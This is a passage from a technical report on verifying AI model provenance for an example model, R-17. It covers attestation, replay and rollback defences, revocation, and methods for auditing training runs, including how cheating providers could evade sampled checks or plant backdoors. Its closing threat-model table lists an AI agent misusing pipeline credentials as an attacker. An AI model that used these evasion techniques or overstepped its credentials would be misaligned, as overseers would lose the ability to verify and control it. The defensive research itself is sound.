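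The safety result contains R-17's digest, so anyone who has December's weights can see that the result doesn't apply to those weights. A company that uses the chatbot over the internet can't make this check because it has no file to hash. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell this kind of access, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to link an evaluation to the model now answering their requests. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. The study used only public information, so large customers may learn more in private.

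The provider of a hosted model can change the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or the safety filter as well as the weights, so the test result should cover all three. The server should report their current digests together with the customer's nonce. A dishonest provider could make the server report false digests. Imamura sketches a remedy for the weights, in which an open-source server inside a TEE hashes the weights it loads and puts the digest into the hardware report. Customers can read the server's code to confirm that it does this.

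Auditors who test a model before release have the same problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that they need to know whether the released model is the one they tested, and when that stops being true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an audit certification lapse or go back for review when something material changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for disclosing a change or repeating the evaluation: a new capability, a drift in behaviour and a changed component. Digests can detect only the changed component.

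Suppose the approvers let R-17 into a trial with 500 households, and the supplier ends the trial because the chatbot quotes wrong prices. An engineer then starts a second trial with the same approval. The model, purpose and recipient all match, so the gate can detect the replay only by checking the approval number against a record of numbers already used.

The gate can store fewer approval numbers if approvals expire quickly. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes tokens that let an AI company fetch a publisher's article once. Each token expires after five minutes, so the publisher has to store only the last five minutes of token numbers, which would be 300,000 at 1,000 tokens a second. R-17's gate makes so few decisions that it can keep every approval number indefinitely.

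The gate must also distinguish a replay from a legitimate retry after a lost connection. Beshane's prototype returns the original decision if a request repeats both the number and the content of an earlier one, and refuses the request if only the number matches. R-17's deployment system would have to treat the repeated decision as the same release. Beshane's design does not cover the case of two data centres that keep separate lists, where each could accept the approval once. The approval should therefore name the one gate that may accept it.

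The last replay in the table becomes possible in December, when the supplier withdraws R-17 and publishes a corrected model, R-18. A download server could keep offering R-17 with all its genuine documents, so the supplier has to sign a separate statement naming the latest version, and renew it often.

### The acceptance test

Let c be the audit certificate, r the safety result, a the approval and v the latest-version statement. D is the digest of the model, t the time on the gate's clock and s the largest error that clock might have. The gate admits the model if and only if

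- c, r, a and v all have valid signatures from keys that the gate accepts for that kind of document and that nobody has revoked, **and**
- D = c.model = r.model = a.model = v.model, **and**
- c.run = a.run, **and**
- a.purpose is the requested use and a.recipient is this gate, **and**
- a.number is not in the list of used approvals, **and**
- v.version is at least the highest version the gate has seen, **and**
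- t + s is earlier than both a.expiry and v.expiry.

For a hosted model, the gate takes D from a signed answer that contains a nonce the gate has just sent. When the gate admits a model, it adds a.number to its list and stores v.version in one step, before the model starts. If it recorded them after the start, a crash in between would let someone reuse the approval. Because it records them first, a crash can use up an approval without starting the model, and the approvers then have to issue another.

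If someone presents R-17 after its withdrawal, its digest won't match the one in v, which is R-18's. If the attacker also supplies an old v, its version number will be too low. A newly installed gate has no stored version number, so it would accept the old v until that statement expires. The permission to use the model expires, but the audit certificate does not, because what happened on 12 November does not change.

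### The Update Framework

The Update Framework is a specification for protecting software updates from these attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where its key belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
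| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot | Online, since a program signs it again at short intervals |

Every signed file has a version number and an expiry time, and the customer's updating program, the client, stores the last copy it accepted. Suppose one team at R-17's supplier publishes the chatbot's weights and another publishes its safety filter, each with its own targets file. When R-18 comes out, the weights file is at version 8, the filter file at version 5 and the snapshot at version 12. The client then does the following:

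1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that a slow download doesn't fail halfway.
2. It fetches any newer root files one by one. Each must have exactly the next version number and enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. The newest must not have expired.
3. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature, version and expiry time.
4. It fetches snapshot 12 and compares it with the timestamp file. It refuses the snapshot if any targets file has gone back to a lower version or disappeared from the list.
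5. It fetches the two targets files, compares them with the snapshot, then downloads the weights and the filter and checks their digests.

In a rollback attack, the download server offers version 7 of the weights file, which lists R-17. A client that has already seen version 8 refuses it. In a mix-and-match attack, the server combines the new weights with version 4 of the filter. Both files have valid signatures, but the supplier never published them together, and snapshot 12 requires version 5 of the filter.

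An indefinite freeze is harder to notice, because the server keeps sending files that were current before R-18 came out. Every check passes until the timestamp file expires. If that file lasts 24 hours, the server can hide R-18 for at most a day. After that the client detects a problem but still can't get R-18, and the specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates. The sample files in the specification all expire in 2030. If a supplier copied this date for its timestamp file, an attacker could hide R-18 for years.

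Someone who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires but can't add a model, which is why keeping that key online is an acceptable risk. According to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if an attacker steals enough root keys.

Attackers can also target the client's stored version numbers. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has broken into the repository raises the version numbers so far that later genuine updates look like rollbacks. To recover, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the keys for either. Software errors can have a similar effect. Intruder's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025) describes a flaw in the client library tough, which stored the wrong timestamp data during a snapshot rollback and then rejected the next update until someone cleared the stored data. Restoring a client from a backup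 also returns its version numbers to earlier values.

### Three ways to show freshness

The Update Framework suits files that customers download from servers they don't trust. A verifier that can communicate directly with the running system has more options, and IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, describes three.

The simplest is a signed timestamp. If the system signs its report at time E and the verifier checks it at time R, the report is fresh enough when

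R − E < limit

where the limit has to allow for the difference between the two clocks. In many TEEs the clock is outside the protected area, so the machine's operator could change it.

With a nonce, the verifier needs only its own clock. It sends the nonce at time N and checks that R − N < limit. It has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. However, a nonce dates only the signature. Suppose the chatbot's server hashed its weights when it started, three days ago, and answers today's nonce within four seconds. The signature is four seconds old at most, but the digest in it is three days old, and someone might have changed the weights since. If V is the time when the server computed the digest, the right test is

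(R − N) + (E − V) < limit

If the limit were one hour, the server would have to hash its weights again. The verifier has to trust the server's figure for E − V. A nonce also doesn't prove which machine answered, as the borrowed NVIDIA reports showed.

The remaining method uses epoch IDs, values that a distributor sends to all servers and verifiers at intervals. The server includes the latest ID in its report, and the verifier accepts the report if that ID is on a short list of recent ones. The list doesn't grow with the number of servers, and only the distributor needs a clock. But an attacker who delays the distributor's messages can make a verifier accept an old report as fresh. The IETF notes that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't prevent this.

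For R-17, nonces suit the hosted chatbot, which can sign a response at any time. Expiry times suit the downloaded files, because a mirror has no key to sign one.

### Certificates meant for reuse

Imamura argues that some certificates need no nonce. A build certificate or an audit certificate from a TEE records a finished computation, so the developer can obtain it before deployment and show the same certificate to every verifier. The verifier separately attests the running system to check that it is running the right program now. It then checks that the certificates refer to the same source code and build settings, and that the digest in the build certificate matches the one the running system reported.

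The argument works for R-17's safety result. Suppose a TEE ran the test in November and certified the score for the weights with digest f87a20cd. In January, a customer sends the chatbot's server a nonce and gets back a fresh hardware report containing the digest of the loaded weights. November's score applies if that digest is also f87a20cd. If the supplier has changed the weights, the digest will differ, showing that the old certificate does not cover them. Putting a customer's nonce into the test certificate would only force the supplier to repeat the test for every customer.

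The claim is too broad for tests that a developer can prepare for, though. Imamura's audit certificate contains digests, the audit settings and the verdict, but no time. The auditor should draw the test questions after the supplier has committed to a model, and this certificate can't show that order. The auditor could fix this by sending a random value after receiving f87a20cd and having the audit program use it to choose the questions. The value would appear in the public audit settings. Because it would be a nonce for the test instead of for each customer's session, every later customer could still reuse the certificate.

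Reuse also assumes that the platform that issued the certificate remains trustworthy. If someone finds a flaw in the TEE, the manufacturer releases an update and revokes the old version. Certificates from the old version then fail, and the developer has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine. How much trouble this causes depends on what the certificate covers:

| Certificate | What happens on reissue |
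|---|---|
| Safety test of R-17 | The weights stay the same, so only the test has to run again |
| Build of the serving software | A reproducible build gives the same digest; otherwise the supplier has to deploy the new build |
| Training of R-17 | A new run generally gives different weights, so the result is a new model |

Imamura discusses reissuing certificates for the audit and the build but not for training, where reissue mostly fails. If the hardware certificate for R-17's training run were revoked, the supplier could replace it only if it had kept everything needed to repeat the run exactly. A timestamp from before the hardware flaw was discovered would help little, because the flaw was probably there all along and someone may already have exploited it. The auditor would have to rely on the platform's own signature, and therefore on the supplier's honesty.

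### When news of a revocation doesn't arrive

A revocation has an effect only if verifiers check for it. Nikon ran into this problem in September 2025 with C2PA, a standard for signed records of an image's origin. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended its C2PA service and revoked every certificate it had issued for it. The picture still passed verification because the available tools did not check for revocation by default, but it failed when users turned that check on. Because of the revocation, Nikon also told honest photographers that their images' credentials no longer counted as proof.

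A gate can make a similar mistake if it treats a missing revocation list as an empty one. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for signed records of AI decisions, distinguishes a check that failed from one that could not run for lack of information, and never counts the second as a pass. R-17's revocation list should have its own version number and expiry time so that the gate can detect when someone withholds it.

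Short-lived permissions reduce the need for such lists. The Update Framework's *Security* states that trust should expire if nobody renews it. For example, the supplier could issue a statement each day that R-17 is the latest version. To withdraw R-17, it would name R-18 in the next statement, and a customer who missed that message would still stop accepting R-17 when the old statement expired. But an attacker who blocked the messages could also shut down a chatbot that is working properly. A reasonable compromise is to refuse new deployments as soon as the statement expires, but let a running chatbot continue for a fixed time with an alarm.

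Customers without an internet connection have to accept a longer delay before they learn of a revocation. For offline checks, GitHub supplies a file of trusted keys that has no expiry date. Anything signed before the customer downloaded the file keeps passing the check, even if it is revoked later. GitHub advises downloading a new file with every delivery of signed material. If R-17's customer ran the chatbot on an isolated network with monthly deliveries, each delivery should include the revocation list and a latest-version statement that is valid for about five weeks. The customer might then run a withdrawn model for about five weeks.

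Clock errors lengthen or shorten all these periods. If a statement is valid for 24 hours and the gate's clock is two hours slow, a freeze could last 26 hours. The margin s in the acceptance test prevents this, but a gate with a correct clock and a two-hour margin then rejects each statement two hours early. An attacker who sets the clock back by a month creates a worse problem, because the gate then accepts statements that expired during that month. The gate can limit the damage by storing the latest time found in any validly signed statement and stopping if its clock shows an earlier time.

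Switching off the expiry check would be a bad way to handle wrong clocks. The Update Framework mentions, as an open question, a mode for applications whose clocks are supposed to be wrong. A client in that mode could no longer use the expiry time to detect a freeze.

### Checking R-17's certificate in 2036

An auditor who looks at R-17 ten years later needs to know whether the platform really signed this certificate in November 2026, and no longer whether R-17 is the latest version or its approval has expired. If the supplier retired key TP-3 as planned and destroyed the private key, the old public key is enough to check this. If someone stole TP-3, the certificate could be a backdated forgery.

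Under Abak's rules, a record whose key has been revoked counts only as internally consistent unless someone other than the signer provides evidence of when it was signed. In Baskaran and colleagues' system, phones sign receipts for the articles they use, and receipts that the central broker has already verified remain valid after Google revokes a phone's key. This is compatible with Abak's rule because the broker had those receipts before the revocation and doesn't rely on the phone's date.

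For R-17, the auditor can accept a certificate with a valid TP-3 signature if

P < K

where P is the earliest time at which an independent party had the certificate, and K is the last time at which TP-3 was certainly safe. Suppose a transparency log recorded R-17's certificate on 12 November 2026. The supplier discovers the theft in June 2028, and investigators conclude that the intruder got in after 31 March. R-17's certificate passes. A forgery dated 2026 that first appeared in the log in May 2028 fails. Using the June revocation date for K would have let the forgery through. Genuine certificates from April and May fail as well, and the supplier can only vouch for them again with a new key.

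The evidence for P also weakens over time, because timestamps and log tree heads are themselves signed. Before the old signature algorithm is broken, the auditor should obtain a new timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm and covers both the certificate and the old timestamp. If the auditor has kept a digest of the certificate since 2026, that digest doesn't have this weakness as long as the hash function remains secure.

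The auditor also needs the notices that link TP-3 to the keys that replaced it. The Update Framework requires a repository to keep every root file it has released, so that a client switched off for years can follow the changes one at a time. R-17's supplier should likewise keep every key notice and revocation list, and give the auditor a copy of each as it comes out.

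## Checking that the recorded training took place

Outside copies and timestamps can show that nobody has changed R-17's ledger since 12 November, but they can't show that the ledger was true to begin with. Suppose the supplier ran only 900 of the 1,200 steps to save money, while the platform wrote all the usual entries at the usual times. Every digest would still match a real file, and the chain would pass verification.

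To detect this, an auditor has to redo some of the training. Repeating all of R-17 would take another 11 hours and 40 minutes on similar machines, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of a run.

### Proof-of-Learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early method, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier re-executes some of these stretches, prioritizing those in which the weights changed most. Another machine usually produces slightly different weights, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded weights.

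In 2023, a team that included several of the original authors reported that a cheating trainer could forge this evidence. The tolerance is one weakness because it lets a cheater shift the model a little at a time without ever exceeding the allowed distance (Xia, Xu and Wang, *ReplayAudit*, 2026).

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tampering such a tolerance allows. The attacker alters the training updates as much as the check permits, pushing the model towards a chosen wrong answer on 100 examples where it is nearly undecided. When the verifier compared weights after every step, the attack changed 60% of an image classifier's answers. When the comparisons were ten or more steps apart, it changed all the answers. On a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack failed when the verifier checked every step but succeeded when checks were 2,000 steps apart. The team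 built this distance check as a comparison for its own method, so the figures apply to the general idea and not to the full 2021 system.

### ReplayAudit: seal first, draw later

ReplayAudit, published in November 2026, requires identical results instead of similar ones. (The "replay" in its name means re-execution.) It is for clients who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The full protocol has five stages:

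1. Client and provider fix the base model, the settings, the dataset's Merkle root and the rule for choosing checks.
2. After each training step, the provider computes a salted digest of a record of that step. The record covers the training state before and after, the batch of data, the specification and the previous record. Every few steps, the provider also stores a checkpoint.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by handing over the last chain value, a Merkle root of all the step records and the digest of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
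4. The auditor takes the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. This value and the chain value together determine which steps to check.
5. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that follow it. The auditor re-executes the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records. A missing file counts as a failure.

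Besides the weights, the checkpoints have to contain the optimizer's state, the random-number generator's state, and the position in both the data and the learning-rate schedule. Without these, the auditor's run could diverge from the original even if the training record is accurate.

Xia and colleagues also tested the effect of removing some fields from each record, using a separate, simplified checker. Without the specification's digest, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the batch's digest, it could train on undeclared data, and without the checkpoint's digest, it could forge a checkpoint.

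The draw has to come after the seal because a provider who knew the chosen steps in advance could compute those honestly and invent the rest. The provider must also be unable to seal twice. If a cheating provider could seal again after seeing the draw, it would only need to change a single salt to get a new chain value and therefore a new choice of steps. With a 59% chance of escaping one draw, it would have an 83% chance of escaping at least one of two, and with enough attempts it would find a draw that missed every bad step. The auditor should therefore accept only one seal, and only before the beacon publishes its value.

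Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps. They planted a false value for the loss (the training error) at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. Ten steps were selected at random. The first seven passed, and the audit stopped at step 35, where the record listed an update size of zero but re-execution produced about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults also caught them.

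The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. That is a long time for a partial check, because the program had to load the model and re-execute 34 steps to examine eight. A supplier can reduce this work by saving checkpoints more often. If R-17's auditor checked 12 steps and the platform had saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, the auditor would re-execute about 306 steps on average, taking three hours. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the auditor would re-execute about 66 steps, taking 39 minutes.

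### How many steps to check

Let N be the number of recorded steps, k the number of bad ones and s the number the auditor draws at random. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The auditor misses every bad step if all s draws fall among the N − k good ones, so the chance of drawing at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With 200 steps, ten draws and one bad step, this is simply 10/200, or 5%. With five bad steps, the chance of missing all of them is

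(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.7717

so P is 22.83%. The table also gives the number of draws needed for a 90% chance, and how large a penalty would have to be to deter a provider who cares only about money:

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance with ten draws | Draws needed for 90% | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 | More than 19 |
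| 5 | 22.83% | 74 | More than 3.38 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 | More than 1.45 |

The last column is (1 − P)/P. It assumes that somebody can actually collect the penalty, which Xia and colleagues did not test.

Random checks are therefore good at catching a provider who fakes steps throughout training. If R-17's supplier had faked 300 of the 1,200 steps, ten draws would have about a 94% chance of exposing it. But random checks would probably miss a single act of sabotage. Someone could replace the weights at step 600 and then train honestly to the end. Only a check that covers step 600 would fail, because every later step follows correctly from the altered weights.

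The actual chance is somewhat higher than the formula gives, because the auditor also re-executes the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculated that, with a checkpoint every five steps, this raises the chance of covering one of five skipped updates from 22.83% to 55%.

### Using training signals to choose the steps

ReplayAudit can also focus its checks on steps that look unusual. It scores each step by how far its update size and change in loss are from the median. About four fifths of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest go to steps chosen at random from the remainder. A high score does not count against the provider, since a step passes or fails based only on its re-execution.

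Xia and colleagues compared this with purely random checks on 100-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each kind of cheating, they worked out how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of drawing a bad step. They then timed audits of that size on an honest run, so that no audit could stop early:

| Kind of cheating | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
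| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 updates skipped | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Guidance made the last audit slower because none of the skipped updates was among the highest-scoring steps, so most of the checks went to steps without a skipped update. Skipped updates also rarely scored high in 200-step runs of the larger model, where the top 15% of steps contained 9 of 15 quadrupled learning rates but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

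The savings are also hard to obtain in practice. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had tampered with, which a real auditor doesn't have. The provider also reports the signals itself. When the researchers replaced the values at the bad steps with smoother ones, the guided method needed 92 checks and the random method 74. For R-17, guided checks could help find accidental errors, but an auditor who suspects the supplier should choose steps at random.

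### What ReplayAudit leaves open

The paper lists seven families of attack. For R-17, they might look like this:

| Attack family | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipping steps | The platform records 1,200 updates but performs 900 |
| Reducing computation | It uses smaller batches or a cheaper base model |
| Forging artifacts | It invents a checkpoint that no training produced |
| Tampering with updates | It adds a push towards a backdoor to some updates |
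| Manipulating randomness | It picks the random seed that gives the result it wants |
| Falsifying the specification | It changes the learning rate or adds undeclared data |
| Breaking the seal | It rewrites the records after the run |

Only a few of these attacks took place in real training runs. A simulation covered six of the attack families, but not the manipulation of randomness.

The simulation also included a control in which the poisoned examples were part of the agreed dataset. As the designers expected, the audit caught none of these cases, because the provider had trained correctly on that dataset.

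The prototype leaves out several parts of the protocol. It draws its random numbers locally instead of from a public beacon, so outsiders would have to trust whoever made the draw. No independent party confirms the time of the seal. The prototype checks each batch's digest and position but includes no proof that the batch belongs to the agreed dataset. Its salts are public, so the digests do not hide anything. The auditor also receives the checkpoints and training batches, which many companies would refuse to hand over.

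### Training Witnesses: checks during the run

The system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 moves the checking to the trainer's own machines, where it checks randomly chosen updates while training continues. In tests, it checked 1% of updates. The verifier needs only the certificate this produces, the starting state and the finished model. The software records each update's fingerprints before deciding at random whether to check that update. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so a trainer cannot keep restarting until the random checks miss the bad updates.

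If each bad update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance that at least one of k bad updates is checked is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 95% for 300 bad updates and 1% for a single one. In experiments on corrupted training data, the system detected nearly all attacks large enough to poison a model, but those attacks were spread evenly over the run.

#### Sketches of the weights

To avoid hashing all the weights after every update, the software hashes a much smaller "sketch" of them. To see how this works, take a row of four weights and record only the sum

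0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ + 0.5w₄

Changing one weight changes the sum, so anyone hiding a change has to alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel out. With several sums that use random coefficients, they have to alter more weights than there are sums. The real system computes these sums for every row of every weight matrix, with coefficients that stay fixed throughout the run.

When the software re-executes an update, it compares the sketches, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state, so such an update would fail if checked. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly so that the change cancels out in the sketch. Only the comparison of the single weight could then reveal the edit, and a model may have billions of weights. Liu and Sharma attempted this attack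 on a model with 100 million parameters. The sketch detected every attempt they report because small numerical errors kept the edits from cancelling out exactly, but this is experimental evidence, not a proof.

#### Searching for a text

The certificate also lets people check whether the training data contained a particular text. The software hashes every sequence of a fixed number of tokens in each batch. An auditor who wants to know whether R-17 trained on the safety-test questions can hash those questions the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the text was in the data and, if the record covers every update, the absence of a match shows that this exact text was not.

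For a fine-tuned model such as R-17, the search covers only the fine-tuning data, so it cannot rule out that the base model was trained on the questions earlier. It would also miss a paraphrased question, because different words give different hashes. Like the unsalted digests discussed earlier, the hashes would let outsiders test guesses about private text, such as a customer's complaint.

#### The hidden program on the trainer's machine

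All this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors. A small program called the attestor signs the certificate and holds the secret values behind the random draws. The low overhead depends on running the attestor on the trainer's own machine, which is a compromise because only obfuscation protects it there (its code is deliberately hard to understand or take apart).

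Liu and Sharma state this as an engineering assumption. Their security proof is for a stronger design, in which the attestor produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster. The measured overhead and the security proof therefore apply to different versions of the system.

Someone who extracted the secrets could predict which updates the software would check, cheat on the others, and sign the result. A long-lived key is used to certify each run's own keys, so if someone could recover a copy of it from the software, every user's certificates would become doubtful, as with AIBoMGen's single key pair.

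Two alternatives would avoid relying on obfuscation. The trainer could run the attestor in a TEE, which brings back the problem of physical attacks, or the auditor could run it on a separate machine. The second option seems better for R-17, but it would require changes to the system, because the attestor currently runs in the same Python process as the training code. For now, the certificate is good evidence if the trainer is careless or moderately dishonest, but not if the trainer has the skill and motive to reverse-engineer the attestor.

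### Enclaves, deposits and zero-knowledge proofs

Other methods make different trade-offs between cost, secrecy and trust.

#### Checks inside an enclave

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which suits providers who won't reveal their weights. AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider stores the values that pass between blocks and gives the client their digests. The client later picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's ordinary processors recomputes them and reports only whether they match. Each block fits into the TEE, although a whole large model would not.

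For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, training took 11% to 36% longer, depending on the size of the blocks. The provider also had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

The choice of blocks matters as much as their number. Checking 5% of all blocks at random would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider who skipped half the steps. If the provider had replaced a tenth of the data, checking 20% of the blocks at random would detect the replacement only 35.9% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would detect it 97.8% of the time.

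Like Proof-of-Learning, AFTUNE allows for rounding differences. In tests, harmful changes to the weights during training were far larger than the rounding errors, so the tolerance did not help the attacker. A more serious objection is that the party suspected of cheating owns the TEE, which leaves the method open to attacks like TEE.fail. Jin and colleagues exclude such attacks.

#### Deposits and a committee

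In OVIG, a committee re-executes randomly chosen stretches of training and compares its gradients with the provider's. The provider puts down a deposit and loses it if a check fails. Honest gradients differ between types of graphics processor, so these differences are measured before the run, and the committee rejects anything outside that range. The committee can therefore use different hardware from the provider's.

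OVIG rejected every tampered stretch in its tests, and the attack that had defeated the distance check changed no answers. OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps under fixed settings, and up to 1.1% of honest stretches when the team reused one dataset's limits for another.

These detection results apply only to stretches that the committee opens. In the main cost example, a run of a million steps has 500 stretches and the committee opens 25, so a single bad stretch has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The deposit is supposed to make up for this. Su and colleagues calculate that about 493 dollars would be enough in that example, rising to 2,436 dollars if the committee opened only 1% of the stretches. Setting the deposit means estimating how much the provider could gain by cheating, which is difficult if the aim is to plant a backdoor.

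The example requires 14.3% more computation, not counting the initial measurements. This figure comes from training about 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, so it may not apply to full training.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step without revealing the data or the weights. It would expose even a single bad step, and the verifier would not need to rerun any steps. But proofs are slow to produce. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per LoRA step, with a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Proving R-17's 1,200 steps would take 6 to 10 hours if its model and batches were similar to theirs.

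These figures look optimistic. Xia and colleagues cite 122 to 249 seconds per step for VeriLoRA, a similar system, which would mean 41 to 83 hours for R-17. The method also replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the models in the 2025 paper slightly worse at predicting text.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Reported cost | Who sees what | Main assumptions |
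|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | The auditor sees checkpoints and training batches | Matching hardware and software; a single seal |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters | The verifier sees the certificate and the starting and final models | Nobody can break the obfuscated attestor |
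| AFTUNE | Training 11% to 36% slower at 8 and 14 billion parameters, plus storage and checks | The client never sees the weights | The provider cannot break its own TEE |
| OVIG | 14.3% more computation in one example | The committee sees data and checkpoints | An honest majority; a provider that responds to money |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 17 to 31 seconds per step in the most favourable report | The verifier need not see the weights or data | Sound cryptography; a proof that covers the whole computation |

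If R-17's auditor is allowed to see the weights and data under a confidentiality agreement, ReplayAudit's approach is the most convincing of these, because it needs neither a hidden program nor special hardware protection. If the supplier refuses that access, running AFTUNE on a neutral company's machines would be a reasonable substitute. None of the five can show whether the agreed data was suitable.

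### Can training be reproduced?

These methods seem to conflict with Cesarano and Monperrus's point that two runs of the same training procedure generally give different weights. Su and colleagues also argue that exact re-execution is difficult in training environments built for speed. But Xia and colleagues re-executed 2,100 steps on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched.

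The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between processor types, software versions and even runs. When Xia and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on a graphics processor and an ordinary one, up to 0.2% of the entries differed. Such differences can accumulate over many steps.

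As in Abdullah X's tests, the exact matches depended on using the same hardware and software. The researchers also chose settings that fix the order of the arithmetic, and started each stretch of training from a checkpoint with the complete training state. Ordinary runs do not meet these conditions, so the two claims are compatible.

Fixing the order of the arithmetic made the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower to train, with the largest slowdown for the longest texts. Computing and storing the digests added less than 1%. These steps changed the accuracy of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by at most 0.011 percentage points.

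The need for matching hardware also limits when an audit can take place. Training Witnesses avoids the problem by re-executing an update on the same machine right after the original. An auditor re-executing part of R-17 in 2036 would have to find ten-year-old processors and their original drivers. The supplier should therefore arrange the check soon after the run and keep the auditor's signed report with the certificate.

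Without matching hardware, the auditor has to accept a tolerance, as in OVIG, or have the trainer record how it rounded its results. Su and colleagues estimate that recording the rounding would add nearly five times as much computing overhead as their method and take more than a thousand times as much storage.

### The distance from frontier training

All these tests are far smaller than the training of a leading model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Liu and Sharma timed their 2-billion-parameter model over 100 million tokens, which comes to about 10^18 operations. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A run at that threshold would be about eight million times as large as Liu and Sharma's test.

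Model size creates practical problems besides the amount of computation. The largest models train on thousands of processors, and to re-execute a step exactly, the auditor would have to reproduce how those processors divided and combined the work. The tests in Training Witnesses used at most two processors. Storage is another obstacle. If AFTUNE's lowest storage figure for the 8-billion-parameter model grew in proportion to the data, a million training examples would need about 64 terabytes. ReplayAudit's checkpoints are small, around 60 megabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only because LoRA trains few weights.

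Peigné and colleagues argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe this work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Sampled re-execution is currently realistic for a fine-tuning run like R-17, but nobody has demonstrated it on anything close to a frontier run.

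## A threat model for tampering and replay

Each defence works only against some attackers and under some conditions. For example, re-executing training steps can expose a supplier that faked them, but it does not protect against a stolen key or a withdrawn model that is still on a download server. A threat model lists, for one system, what needs protection, who might attack it, which check would reveal the attack, and which attacks would still succeed.

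For R-17, eight things need protection. Three are part of the training itself: the inputs (base model, dataset, code, container image and settings), the process and the output model. Three more are the certificates, the keys that sign them and the ledger. The last two are the verifier's software and its list of trusted keys, which are easy to overlook because they are often on someone else's computer. If an attacker can add a key to a customer's list, the customer will accept forged certificates however well the supplier guards TP-3.

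### Attackers by position

Sorting attackers by what they can access is more useful than sorting them by motive, because a careless administrator, a bribed one and an intruder with the administrator's password can all make the same changes.

| Position | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Copy published certificates; replace files on a download server | Has no key to sign anything new |
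| Developer with job access | Choose the data and code; run code inside the job | Cannot write to the ledger or use TP-3 |
| Platform administrator | Change the platform's software, storage and clock | Cannot change the tree heads that outsiders have saved |
| Key holder, rightful or not | Sign a false certificate with any date on it | Cannot insert it into an old log that others have copied |
| Machine owner | Open the servers and extract hardware keys | Cannot control a re-execution on someone else's machine |
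| Ledger operator | Withhold entries or show two histories | Cannot sign as TP-3 |
| Colluding auditor | Pass a bad run; reveal test questions in advance | Cannot make a second auditor's checks succeed |
| AI agent with pipeline credentials | Anything those credentials allow, at any hour | Cannot go beyond them, unless it finds other credentials |

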